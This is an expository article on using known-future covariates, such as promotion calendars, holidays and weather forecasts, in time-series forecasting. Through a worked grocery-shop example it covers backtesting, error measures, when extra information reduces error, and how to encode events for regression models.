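# Known future events and schedules as inputs to time-series forecasts

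## Forecasting from the past and from what is known in advance

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or a region's hourly electricity demand. Most methods estimate the level, trend and recurring patterns of past values and extend them. In many applications, some information about the future is also available. Retailers schedule promotions weeks ahead, grid operators have weather forecasts, and weekdays and public holidays are known years in advance. Forecasters call such inputs known-future covariates, and many current models can combine them with past observations.

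### A shop with a promotion calendar

After closing on a Sunday evening, a grocery shop must forecast how many packets of one brand of coffee it will sell on each of the next fourteen days. It has three years of daily sales and a promotion calendar, with the coffee at 20% off from Thursday to Saturday of the second week.

The target is the series to forecast, here the number of packets sold each day. The forecast origin is the moment the shop issues the forecast, here Sunday evening, and the calculation can't use anything observed later. The horizon is the following fourteen days. Any input other than the target's own past is a covariate, and there are three kinds, depending on when their values become available. The promotion calendar is a known-future covariate because the shop already has its values for all fourteen days on Sunday evening. The daily number of customers is a past-only covariate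 because the shop has counts only up to Sunday. The shop's location is a static covariate because it does not change over time. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with almost the same three examples (holiday dates, customer traffic and store location), but uses the terms "known" and "observed" inputs.

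Known-future covariates can be shared by all series or specific to one. In the retail example in *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE* (2023), holidays and the day of the week are common to all products, while each product has its own discount on a given day.

Whether a covariate is past-only or known-future depends on the information the shop has at the forecast origin, whatever the subject matter. Measured temperature is past-only, but forecast temperature is known-future. The shop's own price list is known-future, and a rival's prices usually are not. *Covariates*, a user guide for the Python forecasting library Darts, gives the rule of thumb that values known in advance make a future covariate and all others must be past covariates. A modeller can always treat a known-future series as past-only by discarding its future rows. Treating a past-only series as known-future requires forecasting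 it first, and Darts deliberately leaves that to the user because it would add a hidden modelling step. A known-future value is only the value on file at the origin and may still change, for example if the shop cancels a promotion.

Real tasks look much like the coffee example. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, one of which is to forecast two weeks of daily sales at the online grocer Rohlik. That task has 5,390 sales series with a median length of 1,046 days, along with one past-only covariate, thirteen known-future covariates and seven static ones. General benchmarks were slow to include such data, and none of the eight others in the paper's comparison has a task with covariates.

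### Two conditional distributions

Write $y_{1:T}$ for the coffee sales from the first recorded day up to the origin $T$, and $y_{T+1:T+H}$ for the sales over the horizon, with $H = 14$. Let $x$ stand for the past-only covariates, $z$ for the known-future ones and $s$ for the static ones. A purely historical model, whose forecast depends only on values observed up to the origin, estimates

$$p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T},\; x_{1:T},\; z_{1:T},\; s),$$

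the probability distribution of the next fourteen days' sales given everything observed so far. A model with known-future covariates estimates

$$p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T},\; x_{1:T},\; z_{1:T+H},\; s).$$

The two models differ only in the block $z_{T+1:T+H}$, which for the shop is the promotion calendar's next fourteen rows. Both may use the record of past promotions. In *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*, Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017) drew a similar contrast at Amazon between the classical task of predicting the next value from a series' recent history and a practical one that adds the history of the covariates, knowledge about the future and static features. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) use essentially the second form, without the static term, for a recent pretrained forecasting model, a network trained once on many series and then applied to new ones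 without refitting. Few models report the whole distribution. Some give a mean or a median for each day, and others give quantiles, such as the number of packets that sales have a 90% chance of not exceeding.

The historical model can respond to any pattern already in the data. For example, coffee sales may have risen since spring, or they may dip for a week after each promotion because customers still have coffee at home. But the model cannot predict that a promotion will raise sales on the second Thursday. If the shop always discounted coffee every six weeks, the model could learn that pattern and extend it, but when promotions are irregular, it can at best spread the chance of one over all fourteen days.

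A model that also receives the calendar can put the jump on the right dates. It may also be able to adjust its forecasts for the days before, when regular customers hold off buying. Wen and colleagues found that, in practice, a distant event such as a holiday can affect the days before it, and they designed their network so that each day's forecast could use the plan for the whole horizon. In Lim and colleagues' forecasting equation, however, the forecast for a given day uses known inputs only up to that day, so the second Tuesday's forecast would not account for Thursday's discount.

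The calendar gives the date and size of a discount but not its effect. A model has to estimate that effect from earlier promotions, and Wen and colleagues note that this requires such events to occur often enough in the training data. With or without the calendar, a model cannot respond to a shock that is absent from both the past data and the plan, such as a rival shop closing without notice on the first Wednesday. If the shop cancels the promotion on Tuesday, only the model with the calendar will forecast a jump that doesn't happen.

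### Where the border between the two kinds of model runs

Suppose the shop sells twice as much coffee on Saturdays as on Mondays. A purely historical model can reproduce this pattern without a calendar. The seasonal naive forecast, the simplest such model, repeats the value from one seasonal period earlier, so next Saturday's forecast is last Saturday's sales. A regression on the previous seven days' sales is more flexible and can also reproduce the pattern, because one of its predictors is always the sales on the same weekday a week before.

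Yet day of the week is itself a known-future covariate, and Lim and colleagues use it as their example of an input that can be determined in advance. If the shop's analyst adds the weekday of the forecast day as a column in the regression, the same algorithm, fitted in the same way, conditions on information about the future. Deleting the column makes it purely historical again. In the general formula in Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir's *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a forecast is a function $g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$ of the available information $\mathcal{X}_t$ and fitted parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{X}_t$ includes future values of external variables where they are known. "Purely historical" therefore describes a model together with its inputs. Algorithms do differ in whether they accept such inputs. As Meyer and colleagues point out, the neural forecasters N-BEATS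 and PatchTST accept only the target's past in their standard form.

A weekday column adds no information to a long, unbroken daily record, because counting forward from the origin shows that day thirteen is a Saturday. The column saves the model from having to infer the weekly rhythm, which matters most when the history it receives is short. In *KITE* (2026), a neural forecaster for room occupancy data receives the phase of the daily cycle, which is 1,440 steps long, directly at the horizon because the history window may not span a full day. Moving holidays are harder to recover from the past. Easter changes date from year to year, so sales from 365 days earlier are not those of the previous Easter. Next week's discount cannot be worked out by counting days.

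### Testing a forecast on the past

The shop can test a model with a backtest. It picks a past Sunday evening as the forecast origin, issues the forecast it would have made then, and compares it with what happened. A single origin is a weak test because, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn, the errors may reflect patterns peculiar to one stretch of the year, so a score from December may not carry over to March. The usual remedy is a rolling origin, in which the analyst moves the origin forward by a fixed step, forecasts again, and averages the errors over all origins. Twenty-six origins two weeks apart would cover almost exactly one year of coffee sales. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, used a test period of one complete year to keep fluctuations within the year from distorting the comparison.

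At each new forecast origin, the analyst must decide how much history to train on and whether to refit the model or only give it the newer observations. An expanding window keeps all data since the first day, which suits short series, while a rolling window of constant length drops the oldest data. A test in *The Nixtlaverse* (2026) on shop sales from the M5 forecasting competition refitted the model at each of three origins, which were at least 28 days apart so that the 28-day horizons did not overlap.

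The computation required limits the number of forecast origins. Shchur and colleagues allow up to twenty for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to ten for datasets with 10 to 2,000, and one for anything larger. The Rohlik sales task has 5,390 series, so it is evaluated on a single two-week period. Averaging over thousands of series makes the score more stable, but the series all share the same holidays and weather, so a model that misjudged one unusual week would score worse across all of them.

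Backtests are prone to leakage, the use of information that was not available at the origin. The shop's archive contains customer counts for every past day, including the days after each pretended origin, and a careless script will include them in the model's inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues describe subtler cases. Some analysts smooth or normalise a whole series before splitting it into training and test periods, which lets later values influence earlier ones. Another case is a one-day-ahead model built on full-day statistics, which cannot run before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is really a same-day model. A backtest may use a known-future covariate's values for days after the origin, but only in the version that the shop held on that Sunday.

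### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose the forecasts for three of the days are 50, 50 and 60 packets, and the shop sells 44, 54 and 89. The third day is the opening day of the promotion. The errors are 6, 4 and 29, so the MAE is 13 packets.

Thirteen packets would be a disaster for a slow-selling spice and a triumph for milk, so comparisons across products need a common scale. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the typical week-to-week change in the series' own history:

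$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $m$ is the seasonal period, seven for daily sales with a weekly rhythm. If coffee sales have differed from those a week earlier by ten packets on average, then $a = 10$ and the three-day forecast above scores 1.3. The scale $a$ comes from the historical record, most of which is ordinary weeks, so this score doesn't show that repeating last week's sales would have done better on those three days. On the first day of a promotion, the repeated value might have missed by fifty. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) explains why the scale should not come from dividing each error by a benchmark's error on the same day, because such ratios have an undefined mean and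 infinite variance. MASE also has a weakness, which is that the score becomes extremely large for products that hardly ever sell, because $a$ approaches zero.

Forecasts that state quantiles need a measure that treats misses above and below differently. For a forecast $\hat{y}$ of the quantile at level $q$, the quantile loss is

$$\rho_q = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if the outcome } y \text{ is at or above } \hat{y},\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat{y}| & \text{if it is below.} \end{cases}$$

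Suppose the model puts the 0.9 quantile of one day's sales at 70 packets. If the shop sells 90, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36. If it sells 50, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. Both misses are 20 packets, but the loss is nine times as large when sales exceed the quantile, so a model minimizes its average loss by setting the quantile high enough that sales exceed it about one day in ten. At $q = 0.5$, misses in both directions are weighted equally and the loss equals the absolute error. Wen and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which halves every value but doesn't change rankings. The scaled quantile loss averages over several levels and divides by $a$. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that MASE is the special case with only the 0.5 level.

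A skill score expresses any of these errors relative to a simple baseline, and higher is better. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes it generally as the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. When a perfect forecast has zero error, this is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's. If the seasonal naive forecast has an MAE of 20 packets and the model has 13, the skill score is 35%. To combine many tasks, Shchur and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios. A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another then scores zero. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would make the model look 25% worse than the baseline.

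A high skill score does not by itself show that the promotion calendar helped. The seasonal naive forecast copies one week, including its random variation, into both weeks of the horizon, and a good model that uses only past data can beat it comfortably by smoothing alone. To measure the calendar's contribution, the shop should run the same model twice from the same origins, with and without the future rows, and compare the errors. Shchur and colleagues did this with two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, and Meyer and colleagues did it with their own.

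## When a known future input should reduce error

Comparing a model's error with and without the promotion calendar measures the calendar's value on one set of data. Probability theory sets an upper limit on that value. It also explains why the value is sometimes zero and why correct extra information can make a model's forecasts worse.

### The variance argument

Let $Y$ be coffee sales on one future day, $H$ everything on record at the forecast origin, and $X$ the calendar's entry for that day. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the best forecast is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible sales figures, weighted by their probabilities given the available information. With the history alone, the best forecast is $E[Y \mid H]$ and its expected squared error is the remaining variance, $\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid H)$. With the calendar as well, the best forecast is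 $E[Y \mid H, X]$ and its expected squared error is $\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid H, X)$.

The law of total variance connects the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid H) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid H, X) \mid H] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid H, X] \mid H).$$

The left side is the error of the best historical forecast. The first term on the right is the error of the best informed forecast, averaged over the calendar entries that are possible given the history. The last term is therefore the gain. Averaged over all histories, the best attainable squared error falls by

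$$E\big[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid H, X] \mid H)\big].$$

Suppose the shop's analyst has not yet opened the calendar. The analyst lists every entry the day might have and works out the forecast for each. The gain from opening the calendar is the variance of those forecasts. It is large if the forecasts differ widely and zero if they are all the same. A variance is never negative, so the best forecast with the calendar is at least as good, on average, as the best one without it.

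The result extends beyond squared error. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved it for any error measure whose expected value is lowest at the quantity being forecast, which includes the quantile loss. For ideal forecasts, computed from the true conditional distribution, more information never raises the expected loss, and the loss stays the same only if the forecasts are identical. Real models fall short of that ideal. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, splits the expected logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened, into a part fixed by the available information and a penalty for the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. A new input can lower the first part and still raise the second.

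### Promotions on random days

Suppose the shop sells 100 packets on an ordinary day, with random noise of standard deviation 10. A promotion adds 40 packets, and promotions fall on a random 10% of days. The best historical forecast is the same every day: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 140 = 104 packets. The informed forecast is 100 on ordinary days and 140 on promotion days, so its mean squared error is just the noise variance, 10² = 100. The historical forecast also misses the variation due to promotions, which adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 40² = 144, for a total of 244. Knowing the promotion schedule therefore reduces the mean squared error by 144. The table gives the square roots of the two errors, in packets.

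| Days | Historical forecast | Informed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 15.6 | 10 |
| Ordinary days | 10.8 | 10 |
| Promotion days | 37.4 | 10 |

A forecast of 104 packets of coffee is 4 too high on ordinary days and 36 too low during promotions. Almost all of the gain from using the promotion calendar comes from the one day in ten with a promotion, so an average over the whole year understates how much the calendar matters on those days, when the shop is most likely to run out.

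The size of the gain depends on the error measure. Knowing the promotion calendar reduces mean squared error by 59% and root mean squared error by 36%. For absolute error, the best forecast from past data alone is the median, about 101.4 packets, which almost ignores promotions. Its mean absolute error is 11.1 packets, and using the calendar reduces this by 28%, to 8.0 packets.

These figures are the best case, but models can also gain on real data. Shchur and colleagues raised Chronos-2's skill score from 40.9% to 47.0% on 42 benchmark tasks by adding covariates. An input reduces error only if it affects the target, the history does not already reveal its value, the record allows an estimate of its effect, and the supplied value is correct. The first two conditions follow from the variance formula, because the forecasts the analyst listed are identical if the calendar entry makes no difference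 to sales or if only one entry was possible. The other two arise because a real shop has to estimate $E[Y \mid H, X]$ from a finite record and then fill in $X$ with whatever is on file.

### The input must affect the target

The input must change the expected value of the target once the history is taken into account. A predictive relationship is enough, so school holiday dates may help to forecast coffee sales even if no one knows why. Deciding whether to hold a promotion requires a causal effect, which is harder to establish. If a discount on tea leaves coffee sales unchanged, the coffee forecast is 100 with or without it, and including the discount does not reduce the error.

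Temperature predicts electricity demand well for a whole country or region, but it may add little to forecasts for small areas. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues, 2018) studied 100 local feeders, the cables that supply a few dozen customers each, in the English town of Bracknell. The average correlation between temperature and load was only −0.14, so a straight-line fit on temperature would explain about 2% of the variance in load. When each series was split by hour of the day, the correlation strengthened to −0.47, or about 22% of the variance. Even that may overstate what temperature adds, because demand and temperature both follow the seasons, and the demand record already contains its own seasonal pattern. Haben and colleagues suggest that the link may be only a correlation, and cite an earlier study of 40 series that found a correlation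 with weather but little effect of temperature on load.

An input may also change the spread of the target without changing its mean. A nearby football match, for example, might make a shop's sales more erratic without raising them on average. Knowing the fixture list would then not improve a forecast of mean sales, but it would improve a forecast of the 0.9 quantile, which the shop needs to decide how much to stock. Holzmann and Eulert show that an extra input improves a forecast of the whole distribution unless the target is independent of that input given the history.

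### The history must not already reveal the input

If the shop holds its promotion every tenth day instead of at random, past sales are enough to predict the next promotion. The historical forecast is then 100 on ordinary days and 140 on promotion days, its error falls to 10, and adding the promotion calendar doesn't reduce the error further.

Most cases lie between these two. If the history implies a probability $p$ of a promotion on a given day, the gain for that day is $40^2\,p(1-p)$. The gain is zero when the history determines whether there is a promotion, 144 at $p = 0.1$, and a maximum of 400 at $p = 0.5$. A shop that always discounts coffee on either Saturday or Sunday, chosen by coin toss, therefore gains more from the calendar on those two days than the shop with rare random promotions gains on any day.

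How much can be inferred from the history also depends on the forecast horizon. *A comparison of univariate methods for forecasting electricity demand* (Taylor, de Menezes and McSharry, 2005) reports that models using only past demand are the norm up to about six hours ahead, while weather is critical beyond a day. This may be because the weather usually changes gradually, so the last few hours of demand already reflect most of its effect on the next few. Demand in the hours before a bank holiday, however, doesn't show that one is coming. Taylor and colleagues smoothed such days out of their data before comparing methods, since online methods that use only past demand generally cannot forecast them. In practice, operators often adjust or override the forecasts for those days by hand.

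An ideal model would ignore a future input that the history makes redundant. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five pretrained forecasting models do so. In the simulated data, the target repeated a covariate's values 8 or 16 steps later, sometimes with added noise. The horizon was 8 steps, so the history already contained everything needed for the forecast. When the covariate's future values were replaced with other random draws, the forecasts of all five models changed. Chronos-2's forecasts changed by about 0.15 on average in one setting, for a target with a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts of a simple regression that had found the correct lag did not change.

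Supplying these useless future values still lowered the average error of two models, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, because they made better use of the covariate's past when they also received its future. It raised the error of two others, $t_0$ and CITRAS-FM. So if a model has lower error with the future rows than without them, that doesn't prove the rows held new information.

### The record must allow an estimate of the effect

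So far the shop has known that a promotion adds 40 packets. Suppose instead that it has only the record of $n$ past promotions, knows the ordinary level of 100 exactly, and takes the average excess over 100 as its estimate. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, this estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Write $\delta$ for the true effect. On the next promotion day the expected squared errors are

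$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \;\text{ if the model includes the event,} \qquad \sigma^2 + \delta^2 \;\text{ if it leaves the event out.}$$

Including the event pays when $|\delta| > \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 10$ and four past promotions, the threshold is 5 packets.

An effect of 40 easily exceeds this threshold. Even a single past promotion would reduce the typical error on the next one to 14.1 packets, compared with 41.2 for a forecast of 100. Suppose that a different event, a local street market, adds only 3 packets, and the record contains four past markets. On market days, a model that includes the market has a typical error of 11.2, compared with 10.4 for a model that ignores it. Including the market makes the forecasts worse even though its effect is real. The shop would need at least twelve past markets before including them reduced the error. Rare events have the same problem,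 since three years of data contain only three Christmases. An effect half as large takes four times as many past events to estimate usefully.

The same threshold holds in a more general regression. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, compared a model with two inputs, whose future values are known, to a model that drops the second. The first has a squared forecast error of $\sigma^2(1 + 3/T)$, where $T$ is the number of past observations. The second has one fewer coefficient to estimate, which lowers $3/T$ to $2/T$, but its noise variance rises to $\sigma^2(1 + \psi^2/T)$. Here $\psi$, the non-centrality, is the input's true effect measured in standard errors:

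$$\psi^2 = \frac{T\beta^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the input's coefficient, $\rho$ is its correlation with the other input, and both inputs have a variance of 1. Except for a small correction when $T$ is small, the second input is worth keeping when $\psi$ exceeds 1.

The factor $1-\rho^2$ matters in retail. If the shop puts coffee on display by the door whenever it cuts the price, $\rho$ is close to 1 and no amount of ordinary data separates the effect of the display from that of the price. *On the identification of sales forecasting models in the presence of promotions* describes this as a common difficulty for promotion regressions, which can have many overlapping inputs, and compresses the inputs with principal component analysis. The shop can still estimate the combined effect of price and display, which is enough for forecasting as long as it keeps using them together.

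The true effect is unknown, so the shop can't check directly whether it exceeds the threshold. Castle and colleagues considered keeping an input only if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is large enough. At $\psi = 1$ the squared t-statistic averages about 2, which suggests a cut-off of about 1.4 (a 16% significance level) instead of the usual 1.96 (5%). Testing makes only a modest difference in a single regression with 50 observations. Compared with always keeping the input, the 5% test lowers the squared error by 1.8% if the input is irrelevant and raises it by about 3% at worst.

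They also considered an input that jumps to a new level just after the origin. If the forecaster knows the future value, the forecast follows the jump and the threshold stays at 1. If the forecaster doesn't know it and assumes the input's past average, the forecast misses the jump whichever model the forecaster chose. Knowing the future value helps only if the input is relevant to the series being forecast. Castle and colleagues warn that keeping irrelevant inputs can make forecasts worse when those inputs shift, because even a small spurious coefficient adds a harmful error when multiplied by a large jump.

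### When the correct model loses

The month of the year is always known in advance, but it can still be worth leaving out of a forecast. Kolassa (2016), in *Simplicity in forecasting*, simulated 10,000 monthly series, each with twelve months of history and twelve months to forecast. Every series had a base level of 140, a seasonal pattern that rose from 0 in January to 16 in June and July and fell back to 0 in December, and noise with a standard deviation of 30. One model was given the exact shape of the seasonal pattern and estimated its strength and the base level. The other estimated only a constant. The seasonal model had the correct form and fitted the twelve historical months better, but its forecast error was not lower than the constant model's in any month of the following year.

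The threshold explains the result. The seasonal pattern has a standard deviation of about 5.5 around its average, so with twelve observations $\psi$ is roughly 5.5 × √12 / 30 = 0.63. For each month, misjudging the strength of the pattern therefore adds about 2.5 times as much squared error as ignoring the pattern. The difference is greatest in the months furthest from the yearly average, and Kolassa found that the correct model's losses were concentrated in January, June, July and December. With three years of history, $\psi$ would rise to about 1.09 and the seasonal model would win narrowly.

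Kolassa lists similar weak signals in retail, such as day-of-week patterns for slow-selling products and the effect of weather on one product in one shop. All of these are available in advance, at least as forecasts. Because the correct model fit the past better, a good fit is no reason to include them. The shop needs to backtest them on later data.

### Pooling many series

A single coffee brand has few promotions, but a supermarket chain has thousands of products. If 100 products share the same promotion effect and each has had four promotions, the chain can estimate that effect from 400 events. The threshold falls from 5 packets to 0.5, so an effect of 3 packets becomes well worth including.

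Products respond differently to promotions. Suppose their true effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3 packets. Using the average for every product then adds about 9 to the squared error on promotion days, beyond the noise. Estimating each effect separately from four promotions adds 25. By the σ/√n rule, a separate estimate is better only if the product's effect differs from the average by more than 5 packets. A weighted mixture of the two does better than either. Here the best weights are about 26% on the product's own record and 74% on the average, which adds only 6.6. The weight on the product's own record grows as the product accumulates promotions.

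Kolassa recommends hierarchical models and regularisation for weak signals, because both make estimates less variable in exchange for a little systematic error. Hierarchical models estimate groups of series together, while regularisation works within a single series by pulling estimated coefficients towards zero or some other default.

*SKU demand forecasting in the presence of promotions* (2009) compared methods for forecasting sales of individual products in a European grocer's stores, and found that pooling data almost always improved the models. Simple methods based on past sales did very well in weeks without promotions. During promotions, regression trees, which split the data into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, improved accuracy substantially when they had explicit promotion inputs. The more elaborate inputs helped only with the more advanced methods, which suggests that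 simple models could not use the extra information.

Pooling is less effective when products share their noise. If the chain discounts all 100 products on the same four weekends, rain on one of those weekends affects sales of all of them. If this shared noise has a standard deviation of 3 packets, the standard error of the estimated average effect can't fall below 3/√4 = 1.5 packets, however many products the chain adds. Adding promotion dates would improve the estimate more than adding products.

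### The supplied value must be right

Even when the first three conditions hold, a forecast can fail if the calendar is wrong. On the day of a cancelled promotion, the informed forecast of 140 misses by 40 packets on average, while the historical forecast of 104 misses by 4. Pretrained models can fail in the same way. In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations, Chronos-2's mean absolute error was 0.80 without a covariate, 0.59 with accurate future values, and 1.26 when the future values became unrelated to the target without warning.

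## Encoding events and using them in regression models

To use a promotion calendar in a regression, the shop's analyst has to turn its dates and offers into numeric columns with one value per day, covering both the three-year record and the fourteen days ahead. These columns determine which effects the model can represent and how many past events it can use to estimate each one.

### On/off indicators

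The simplest column is an indicator, or dummy variable, which is 1 on days with the event and 0 on all other days. Its coefficient is the event's average effect. An attribute with several categories needs several columns. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* (2018) uses six columns for the seven days of the week. A row of six zeros identifies a Sunday, and each coefficient measures the difference between one of the other days and Sunday. If there were a seventh column, the seven would add up to 1 on every day, and the regression could not separate their effects from the intercept.

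Holidays can share a column or have one each. Suppose Good Friday increases coffee sales by 30 packets and New Year's Day reduces them by 50. A single column for both has a coefficient of about −10 and misses by 40 packets on each day. Separate columns avoid this, but three years of data give only three observations of each holiday. With daily noise of 10 packets, the standard error of each effect is 10/√3, or about 5.8 packets, which is still much smaller than 40. A shared column works better for holidays with similar effects, because the estimate then uses more days.

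An indicator that is 1 on only one past day makes the model fit that day's sales exactly. As SAS's *Limitations of Intervention Predictors* points out, this removes the day from the analysis. That is useful for a one-off event such as a power cut, because the unusual figure no longer distorts the other coefficients. If the event will recur, however, the coefficient carries all of that day's noise into the forecast for its next occurrence, and the perfect fit is no evidence that this forecast will be accurate.

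Indicators are wasteful for long cycles. A yearly pattern in daily data would need 364 of them, each with three observations behind it. The textbook's alternative is a set of sine and cosine waves called Fourier terms,

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right), \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots, K,$$

where $m$ is the length of the cycle, here about 365 days. Three pairs describe a smooth yearly pattern with six coefficients, and the analyst can compute their values for any future date. Such smooth waves cannot follow a one-day spike, so holidays still need their own columns.

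### Days before and after an event

A promotion can also lower sales on the days before and after it. ISBA (2024), the British advertisers' association, advises testing for both effects and notes that delayed effects are often easier to identify than anticipatory ones. The usual encoding adds a separate indicator for each nearby day, for example the day before the promotion opens and each of the three days after it closes.

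The column for the day before an event is a known-future covariate that takes its value from the next day's calendar. The shop therefore needs the calendar for one day past the horizon to forecast the horizon's last day.

Some event effects build up over weeks. Stitch Fix's *tis the season to be bayesian* (2020) contrasts a shop whose sales climb throughout the month before Christmas with a brunch restaurant whose customers arrive in a single spike on Easter Sunday. A countdown, the number of days left until the event, suits the shop. In a linear regression, the analyst would cap and rescale the countdown so that it stays at 0 until thirty days before Christmas, then rises steadily to 1 on Christmas Eve. With three years of data, this ramp has one coefficient estimated from ninety days, whereas thirty separate daily indicators would have only three observations each. The drawback is that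 the ramp can only represent a straight-line climb in sales.

### Moving holidays and partial periods

Easter Sunday can fall on any date from 22 March to 25 April, and many American retail series rise just before it, according to *Issues in Estimating Easter Regressors Using RegARIMA Models with X-12-ARIMA*, a US Census Bureau study. In daily data, an indicator variable for Easter moves with the holiday. In *Modeling of Holiday Effects and Seasonality in Daily Time Series*, McElroy, Monsell and Hutchinson (2018) estimated moving-holiday effects directly from daily retail sales.

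Monthly data need fractions. NumXL's *Calendar Effects* assumes that the effect covers the $w$ days before the holiday and gives each month the value

$$E(w,t) = \frac{N_t}{w},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of those days that fall in month $t$. Easter 2026 was on 5 April. With a ten-day window, six of the days fell in March and four in April, so March gets 0.6 and April 0.4. In 2027 Easter falls on 28 March and March gets the whole effect.

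A model with monthly seasonality already includes the average effect of Easter, so its Easter variable needs to measure only the departure from that average. Tramo, a program for seasonal adjustment, subtracts 0.5 from the variable in both March and April (*Easter holiday*), which gives March a value of 0.1 in 2026 and 0.5 in 2027. According to the Census Bureau's *Modeling and Model Selection for Moving Holidays*, a model that ignores moving holidays often forecasts less well. Standard exponential smoothing cannot include such a variable, which is one reason why forecasters with holiday-sensitive series use regression.

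When a shop adds its daily sales up to weeks, a promotion from Thursday to Saturday covers three days out of seven, so the promotion column for that week is 3/7, or 0.43. A value of 1 would treat it like a promotion that lasts all week. If promotions multiply sales instead of adding a fixed number of packets a day, a better weight is the share of normal weekly sales that falls on the promoted days. For a shop that usually sells 100 packets on Thursday, 120 on Friday and 140 on Saturday, out of 700 a week, that share is 0.51.

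### Discount depth

An on/off indicator treats 10% off and 40% off as the same event. Replacing the 1 with the size of the discount lets the model distinguish them, but the modeller must then choose the shape of the response. The price–demand relationship is not linear, as the textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* stresses. Suppose every past promotion was 20% off and raised sales from 100 to 140 packets. A model that is linear in the discount adds 2 packets per percentage point. A model that is linear in the logarithms of price and sales has a constant elasticity, here ln 1.4 / ln 0.8 = −1.51. For small price cuts, this means sales rise by about 1.5% for each 1% cut.

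| Discount | Linear in the discount | Constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 117 |
| 20% | 140 | 140 |
| 40% | 180 | 216 |

The two models give the same values for the past, but their forecasts for a 40% discount differ by 36 packets. The shop's records can't show which forecast is more accurate, because every discount in them was 20%.

### Dynamic regression

Once the columns exist, the simplest model is an ordinary regression of sales on them. It has a weakness, which is that its errors are rarely independent from day to day. If coffee sold well on Wednesday for some unrecorded reason, it will probably sell well on Thursday too. A regression with autocorrelated errors uses this persistence:

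$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t = \phi\,\eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is sales, $x_t$ is the promotion indicator, $\eta_t$ is the departure of sales from the regression's prediction, and $\varepsilon_t$ is unpredictable noise. The constant $\phi$ determines how much of today's departure carries over to tomorrow. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos allow $\eta_t$ to follow any ARIMA model, which combines past values, past shocks and differencing (working with changes instead of levels). Many authors call the result dynamic regression.

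To forecast $h$ days ahead, the model adds an event part to a historical part:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \underbrace{\beta x_{T+h}}_{\text{event part}} + \underbrace{\beta_0 + \phi^h \eta_T}_{\text{historical part}}.$$

Suppose the shop ordinarily sells 100 packets a day, a promotion adds 40 a day, and $\phi = 0.5$. The shop sells 120 packets on a Wednesday without a promotion, so $\eta_T = 20$, and a promotion runs from Thursday to Saturday.

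| Day | Event part | Historical part | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Friday | 40 | 105 | 145 |
| Saturday | 40 | 102.5 | 142.5 |
| Sunday | 0 | 101.25 | 101.25 |

Wednesday's surplus of 20 packets halves each day. For a promotion eleven days after the forecast origin, as in the shop's fourteen-day plan, only about 0.01 packets of that surplus would remain, while the event part would still be 40.

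The calendar also improves the historical part of the forecast, even for days without events, because the model can subtract the effects of past events from past sales. Suppose a forecast is made on the last evening of a promotion, when the shop has sold 160 packets. The regression predicted 140, so the departure is 20 and the forecast for the next, ordinary day is 110. An autoregression on sales alone, with the same average and the same $\phi$, starts from a departure of 60 and forecasts 130.

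In their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos modelled daily electricity demand from the maximum temperature, its square and a workday indicator, with ARIMA errors. They included the square because demand rises on both cold and hot days. They then forecast fourteen days from 1 January 2015, using the actual workdays and an assumed temperature of 26 degrees throughout. The forecasts dropped on non-working days, and they were low overall because demand had slowed at the end of 2014 and the ARIMA errors carried the slowdown forward. They caution that prediction intervals from such a model treat the future covariate values as certain, so an interval based on an assumed temperature is too narrow.

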